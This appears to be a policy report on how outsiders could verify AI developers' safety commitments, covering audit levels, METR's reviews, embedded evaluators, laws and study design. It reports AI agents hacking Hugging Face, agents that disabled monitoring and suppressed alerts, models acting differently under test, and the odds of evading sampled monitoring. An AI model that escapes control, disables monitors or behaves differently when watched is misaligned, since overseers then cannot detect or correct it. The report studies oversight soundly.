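| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also samples of training logs, records of computing power, safety cases, and interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
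| AAL-3 | Several years | Also the inner workings of all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, inspection of computer chips, and surprise visits by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

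At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. It would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the company released. It could then conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for that model.

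A reliable compliance review needs roughly AAL-2 access, because an auditor at AAL-1 can't tell whether staff do what the documents require. AAL-3 would make most concealment difficult. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody trusts the company at all, such as when the United States and China each want to verify an agreement between them.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They called their cost estimates highly uncertain.

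They also want audit results to expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold, because a developer can change a model, its filters or the software around it within days. Aldern's audited emissions for 2025 will still be right in 2030, but an audit of an AI model in March may provide little information about the version that people use in May.

### Internal models and stolen weights

Developers use many models that the public never sees. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models and takes no payment from developers for its assessments. A verifier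 that examined only released models would have had no reason to look at that research model.

For internal models, a verifier would need a list of every model in use, including experimental ones, a record of what each can access on the company's network, and the share of their activity that is monitored. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the 10% were a random sample and the monitoring caught all misbehavior in it, a model that misbehaved once would have a 90% chance of escaping notice, and one that misbehaved ten times would have a 35% chance.

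Checking commitments on information security requires different evidence. A reviewer could compare the list of people allowed to copy a model's weights with the log of who copied them, and could hire specialists to try to steal them. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and that OpenAI has promised outside audits of its security controls. But ISO 27001 mainly concerns how a company manages security, much as the chemical industry's certificates concerned how companies managed pollution. A certificate doesn't show that the weights would be safe from a determined foreign intelligence service.

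### What outsiders have examined so far

METR has published several examinations of what happens inside AI companies. These are the main ones from 2026:

| Subject | Access | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Most of the systems and records behind Anthropic's answers |
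| The use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about safeguards | Risks other than agents deliberately causing harm inside the company |
| The attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 records of agents' activity, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | Safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
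| The speed of AI research at Anthropic | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, plus staff interviews | Most other parts of Anthropic's safety framework |

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found some of Anthropic's reasoning less convincing. To show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them.

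Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The review therefore improved the report, but the improvement doesn't mean the model became safer. In an earlier pilot review of the same kind, METR (2025) also interviewed key employees.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. A reviewer who checked only whether the risk was low would have missed how weak Anthropic's case had been.

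METR wrote in its study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), that it had received more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the public report (METR, 2026).

For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed on seven questions with the company in advance. They couldn't use the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records it had selected, then a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps.

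They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Any verifier that depends on a company for its data could use this method.

But the records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR reported that the agents made mistakes, which it took some time to notice, and that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

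This investigation doesn't fit any of the four assurance levels. Access to the agents' reasoning was deeper than AAL-1 requires, but six days is shorter than even AAL-1 allows. The investigation also examined one incident rather than auditing the company.

In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, for skills such as hacking, biology and software development. They tested Claude's safeguards too, to see whether users could get around them. The institutes stressed that they had limited time. Such tests show some of what a model can do, but they don't establish whether the developer followed its framework, protected the weights or controlled its internal models.

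### A threshold that nobody could settle

METR has come closest to checking a framework's own threshold, in its work at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

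One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it raised the speed to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, just below double. But the range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and well above the threshold. METR's measure also covers only well-specified tasks, on which AI may be improving faster than on others. A numerical promise can therefore still be very hard to check, even for experts who spent about eleven weeks with the company's data.

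METR's staff still judged whether thresholds had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" already seemed to have been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was more cautious about the models that existed in mid-July. It agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold.

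METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could hardly have discovered this themselves. The commentator thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

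### Leaks and redactions

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since a reviewer may learn where their defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a badly configured system during a security review and later used the flaw to access data from the bank Capital One.

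Homewood and colleagues reply that banks and defence firms manage similar risks. A developer can vet reviewers, log every file they open, divide the work so that nobody sees everything, and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its own premises. A review may also find security flaws before a thief does.

These measures protect secrets during the review but don't settle what the reviewer may publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

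His argument is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment. METR had the right to state whether the missing evidence mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That helps, though readers still have to trust METR. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted report and could inspect the auditor's work.

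### Cost

The fees are small for the largest developers. Even a $1 million audit would hardly matter to Anthropic, which was preparing what could be the largest stock market debut in history when METR published its findings. The cost could be prohibitive for a small developer, because some of the work is the same whatever the company's size. Computing adds to the bill. In six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free.

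Senior staff's time may be harder to spare, particularly during an emergency. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the reviewer's requests and doing an internal review first, so the outsiders don't spend time on problems the company could have found itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, likewise regards outside assessment as a complement to internal work. Internal reviewers know the company better, while outsiders are more independent. But this division of labour is convincing only if the outsiders can choose which parts of the internal work to repeat.

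### False confidence and staff who hold back

A favourable review can make people less careful than they would have been without one. The review may be favourable because the reviewer saw too little or wants to be invited back. METR admits that, while drafting and editing its report on the Hugging Face attack, it kept in mind that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stood by its findings. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

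The usual answer is that a reviewer should state exactly what it examined, how confident it is and when the result expires. This helps people who read the whole report, but a customer or politician who hears only that a developer "passed" will not know whether the review was minimal or comprehensive, just as a shopper who saw a privacy seal didn't know what its rules left out.

Employees may also withhold what they know because they fear retaliation or hope their shares will gain value after a release. The company's lawyers may worry that a written warning could be used against the company in court. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and bonuses for compliance. Anonymity would have been hard to guarantee in Anthropic's survey of 16 people, but an outside body could at least have collected the answers without letting Anthropic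 know which employees to ask again.

A reviewer can also check what staff say against system logs. In the earlier example, the log would have shown that the model was in use on 20 May even if the engineer had kept quiet. But Homewood and colleagues rate system logs as highly confidential, which makes them among the hardest evidence for an outsider to obtain.

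## Who would appoint the verifier of an AI developer, and what would follow from a bad finding?

In late 2026, AI developers mostly choose their own verifiers and usually decide for themselves how to respond to a bad finding. California and New York can fine a developer for breaking its published rules, but neither state requires an outsider to check whether the developer follows them. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union can impose much larger fines and send in experts it chooses.

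### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and ask staff about decisions as they make them. Earlier reviewers mostly read finished reports or visited for a few days.

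The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although the company thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Neither arrangement exists yet. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It could probably afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but a damning report would raise awkward questions about software its own staff use.

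METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, is in a stronger position. It relies on donors and public bodies for funding rather than on AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly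 defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the withheld information.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freer publication rights. That prospect could make SecureBio more cautious about criticising Anthropic, even if Anthropic would welcome criticism.

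The developers had asked for more control than this. In September both had publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence. But according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. METR's final terms suggest that a well-known evaluator that doesn't need a developer's money can negotiate, though a new firm looking for its first contract will find that harder.

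### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. The other two are Transluce, which also evaluates models, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings.

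*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which show how much a developer can control without a veto. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can't tell readers about the outage, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

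Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

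Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a much larger conflict of interest than one that only collects a fee.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not provide the employee-level access Altman pledged. The restrictions on interviews and messages support his conclusion. A pledge to host verifiers is also a self-set target, and nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI meets it.

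### One page from the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
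- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and the company's response.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the task of supervising it. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. The example is a good one, even though Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter requirements.

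The voluntary arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | The public, apart from redactions | Bad publicity, and whatever Anthropic decides |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports | Whatever Anthropic decides |
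| Auditor under the accord | The developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

A board committee can tell executives to delay a model. But its members also have to consider what a delay would cost the company, and outsiders may never learn that the auditor found anything wrong.

The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force created in early October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

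### Laws that turn promises into duties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers listed topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors. But the developer decides what to promise on each topic, so it could comply by describing a very modest role for outsiders.

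| Law | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Must an outsider check? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Only indirectly, through its duties to assess and reduce severe risks | The Code of Practice asks for outside testing of models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

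The two American laws mainly penalize broken promises, missing reports and false statements. In the earlier example, the system log showed engineers using a model two weeks before the safety officer approved it. This would break SB 53, but California's attorney general could act only after finding out about it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the log.

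An annual audit like the one in Illinois' SB 315 makes it more likely that someone will. How much more depends on the access the auditor gets and on who appoints it. If developers can choose their own auditors, the pressures that produced false reports in Gujarat could recur, even though the audit is compulsory.

The EU's law, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft, whatever their own frameworks promise. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires a framework, reports to the EU's AI Office, and tests by independent outsiders. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

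This is closer to testing the product than to a compliance review. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. That power lets the Commission, rather than the developer, choose the verifier, which none of the voluntary arrangements does. Its effect will depend on how often the Commission uses it.

### Ten minutes of revenue

The size of the fine matters because, under the condition given earlier (p × L ≥ A), a company that cares only about money keeps a promise if its expected loss from breaking it is at least as large as its gain. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, and delaying a model until it meets the developer's own rules would cost $200 million in lost sales. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which would be far too small on its own even if someone were certain to notice the breach. The EU's maximum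 fine for this developer would be $1.5 billion, so a 14% chance of receiving it would be enough.

A developer could lose much more than the fine if customers left or a court found that it had misled the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

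California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from those practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of a million misled customers as one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

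OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The allegations are unproven, and the case may take years. But it shows that a state can sue over a company's safety claims without a verifier, at least after a serious public incident. Without an incident, the attorney general would have had much less evidence.

### Promising less

A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by making its rules easier to keep. For example, it could replace "no one may use a model before the safety officer approves it" with "we normally seek approval before wide internal use", and then nobody could prove a breach from the log.

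SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and explain why it made the change. But no one has to approve the change, so the law resembles a climate scheme that lets companies choose any target and then checks whether they meet it.

A developer can also put its legal duties and its voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company may reasonably want to try out demanding rules without risking a fine for every slip. But SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework may then not apply to promises in the voluntary policy, though false statements about either document could still get the company into legal trouble.

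This is a drawback of binding promises, but I don't think it outweighs the benefit if the law also sets a minimum. When the minimum is demanding, a company can drop only the promises that go beyond it. The EU's duties come closest to such a minimum, though phrases such as "adequate" security leave it largely unclear how much a company must do.

### Candour

Publishing bad findings gives customers, investors and prosecutors something to act on, but a company can also suffer for being honest. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to write such reports, or not to invite outsiders who would.

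Hiding a problem is also risky for a company, because it will look worse if a prosecutor later finds that it knew than if it had disclosed the problem itself. The company's incentive to disclose problems therefore depends on how likely hidden ones are to be discovered, and evaluators with access to its systems make discovery more likely.

One compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board, and in some cases to a regulator. Homewood and colleagues add that employees could read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. Employees are useful readers because they can tell when a report doesn't match what they see at work.

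Publication also lets competitors see the findings, which confidential reports do not. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers decide how much risk is acceptable by looking at what competitors have released. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards, for example, applies only if it has strong evidence about those safeguards, and it may never get that evidence without credible public reviews.

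### Few verifiers, and they need to be invited

A verifier of AI safety commitments needs people who understand how models can fail and people who know how to test a company's procedures. Desai argues that neither skill automatically qualifies someone to assess everything. Homewood and colleagues consider consultants, law firms and security auditors, as well as accountants and AI evaluators.

If each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index hosted six evaluators, as Anthropic does, they would need 54 in total. The companies may make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, measures under discussion in October included barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but prevent an evaluator from directly comparing two companies' safeguards. The companies have some reason to worry about leaks, since METR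 disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

Access is the more serious constraint, because money can train more evaluators but can't guarantee them access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR is independently funded, but this concern still applied when it wrote up the Hugging Face attack.

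More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Developers could write these conditions into their contracts with verifiers, but a contract for one assessment can't stop a developer from choosing a different verifier for the next.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Anthropic's preferred remedy is pooled or government funding, under which no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company. Developers might pay into the pool in proportion to their revenue, so that small ones could afford a review. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. But METR's experience suggests that a pool would make evaluators only partly independent if each company still decided which of them to admit.

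For the verifier to be independent, someone other than the developer has to appoint it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or decline to invite them back. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would go further, but so few organisations are qualified that only two or three might remain in the draw after excluding those with conflicts of interest.

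Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and such waiting periods. Rotating auditors regularly would help prevent the friendships and blind spots that may affect factory inspectors who return to the same site. But a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems, and even METR needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of records from OpenAI.

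Licensing would let a public body remove bad auditors:

- California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct.
- California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get some legal protection if someone sued them over harm from their AI.
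- Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The proposal in SB 813 would reward a good finding with legal protection rather than punish a bad one. This could attract companies that would avoid a voluntary audit, because legal protection may be worth far more to them than a better reputation. It would also give them a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier, just as the websites with the worst practices had reason to seek an undemanding privacy seal. Unless the state checked certifiers closely enough to catch those that compete by being lenient, the protection would go to the companies that least deserve it.

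Brundage and colleagues also want governments to clarify whether insurance covers AI risks and to require explicit coverage from developers that sell to them. A bad finding could then automatically raise a developer's premium. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and an audit leads the insurer to raise its estimate of the yearly chance of a full payout from 0.5% to 1.5%. The expected payout rises from $5 million to $15 million a year, so the annual premium should rise by at least $10 million. Fixing the problem would save the developer that money every year, even if no regulator read the audit report.

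This works best for losses an insurer can pay. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the premium reflects only 1% of the damage. Insurance therefore gives the weakest incentive to prevent the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly target.

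## How could one find out whether verification changes what AI developers do?

The best way to find out would be to choose by lottery which developers get a verifier first, and have one team audit all of them, including those still waiting. With only eight developers, such a study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one. Comparing verified and unverified commitments within each company gives more evidence, but it can mislead if staff neglect the commitments that nobody checks.

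Nobody seems to have run such a study on AI developers. Unless a source is named, the measures and designs below are original suggestions, and the figures for developers are invented.

### Four obstacles

There are few developers to compare. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found public safety frameworks from only twelve, while the climate studies covered hundreds or thousands of companies. Collecting thousands of log entries from each developer doesn't solve this, because a company's entries all reflect the same managers and rules. Each company is therefore one group, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to the statistics of grouped data, stresses that the number of groups matters more than the number of observations.

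The developers that invite verifiers also differ from the rest, so selection could make verification look effective even if it changed nothing.

AI safety also has no agreed measure like a tonne of carbon. Even changes in a published text are hard to classify. Zhu had two AI models classify a sample of changes using his written rules. Their classifications matched his closely on whether a change was material, but much less closely on whether the developer had announced it. No other person classified the changes independently.

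Finally, new laws and incidents affect developers at the same time as verification. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, reports that both existing and expected regulation help staff get funding for responsible AI work. A developer that hires a verifier in late 2026 and then improves may be preparing for New York's law or reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, rather than responding to the verifier.

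Comparing conduct before and after a law has the same problem. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of the material changes in three revisions of safety frameworks made before California's SB 53 took effect, and 67% in five revisions made afterward. A few large revisions account for most of the changes, so the increase doesn't show that the law made developers less open, and Zhu says the comparison supports no causal claim.

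Other recent research is at a similarly early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it too early to assess in detail how new transparency laws affect companies' risk management. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4 million documentation pages and 73 million records of changes on Hugging Face, along with users' discussions. They found only about 1,500 explicit mentions of the EU's AI Act, and the statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible for it rather than how anyone achieved it. But whether a developer mentions the law does not show whether it complies, and the study had no comparison group.

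### What to count

Scorecards based on public documents can't show whether conduct changed. A study would need outcomes that a team with access to a developer's records can count:

| Outcome | How to count it | How the number could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests done before release | Share of the tests in the framework with recorded results before anyone used the model | The developer makes the tests shorter or easier |
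| Time from finding to repair | Share of problems that a retest confirms as fixed within 90 days | Staff record problems late or call them minor |
| Releases delayed | Difference between the planned date, recorded in advance, and the actual one, with the reason | The plan contains spare time, or the delay has a commercial cause |
| Departures from the framework | Number of failures that a later audit finds | The developer weakens the rule first |

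The 90-day limit prevents the common mistake of comparing average repair times, which leave out problems that are never fixed. Suppose one developer fixes five of its ten problems in 10 days each and never fixes the rest. Another fixes five of its ten in 10 days each and the other five in 60 days each. The first developer looks faster because its average repair time is 10 days, compared with 35 at the second. But within 90 days it has fixed only half of its problems, while the second has fixed all of them.

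Delays are the hardest outcome to interpret. A verifier who finds a serious problem may cause a delay, but good verification could also lead a developer to start its tests earlier and release the model on time. Researchers should therefore record the reason for each delay and not assume that more delays mean better verification.

Departures from a developer's framework are probably the best main outcome, provided the auditors use the version in force when the study began. Zhu found that three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. He also found nine files whose text developers had changed without changing the version number. An auditor who used the latest text would record better compliance after a developer weakened a rule. Researchers could keep the starting version and record every later weakening as a separate outcome.

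They should also choose the main outcome before seeing any results. With four unrelated outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 19%.

None of these outcomes measures danger directly. The study would show whether verification improves compliance with the commitments, but a separate review would still have to judge whether the commitments are adequate. Serious incidents are closer to what people care about, but they are too rare to compare between a handful of companies over a year.

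### Why the same audit must cover both groups

Verification can make a developer look worse because it uncovers more breaches. Suppose a verified developer and an unverified one each break their rules 20 times in a year. A verifier with access to system logs finds 16 of the first developer's breaches, while journalists find two of the second's. The verified developer then appears to have committed eight times as many breaches. If verification had halved its breaches to ten, the verifier would still have found about eight, four times as many as the journalists found. Assured companies can appear to pollute more than unaudited ones for the same reason.

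Different checkers can reach very different results on the same companies. New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, but the state auditors also judged the city's reviews inaccurate, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

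One team should therefore audit both groups at the end of the study, with the same questions and access. It should not include the original verifiers, who might want to show that their work had succeeded. Ideally, the team also wouldn't know which developers had been verified, though staff may accidentally reveal this.

Differences in record-keeping can still distort the comparison. If the verifier persuades a developer to keep better logs, the final audit will find more of that developer's breaches. All developers would need to keep the same logs from the first day, and the auditors should report missing entries separately.

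The unverified developers will also know that a final audit is coming and may behave better because of it. The study would then measure how much verification changes behavior beyond the effect of expecting one audit, which is probably less than verification's full effect.

### Start dates and lotteries

If developers start verification at different times, researchers can use difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. But companies that choose their own dates may start just when they were going to improve anyway. The time between start dates can also be too short. Anthropic gave METR access only about a month before OpenAI named its assessors, which leaves almost no time to observe one company with a verifier and the other without. A law that requires audits of every developer from the same date leaves no unaudited developers for comparison.

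Setting the order of review by lottery solves the problem of chosen dates. Every developer eventually gets a verifier, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. New laws and incidents will affect both groups, and any difference in the size of their effects is due to chance.

But with only eight developers, a random draw can easily produce uneven groups. If four go first, the two largest developers end up in the same group 43% of the time. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) warn in *Inference with few treated units* that such imbalances are more likely in small studies and can make the usual tests misleading for the groups actually drawn.

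The organisers could require the draw to put one of the two largest developers in each group. Developers in the second group may start preparing early, which would be good for safety but would hide part of the effect. The comparison also ends once the second group starts, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

### What eight developers can show

The number of ways to choose four developers out of eight is

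8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

If verification has no effect on any developer, each developer would have had the same number of departures in either group. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the groups for all 70 possible draws. The one-sided p-value is the share of these draws in which the verified group would have done at least as well as it actually did.

Suppose the final audit finds these departures:

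| Group | Departures at each developer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verified first | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.75 |
| Still waiting | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 7.25 |

Only one other draw would have given the verified group a lower total, by including the developer with five departures instead of the one with six. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. It would have been the smallest possible, 1/70 or about 0.014, if the verified group had contained the four lowest numbers.

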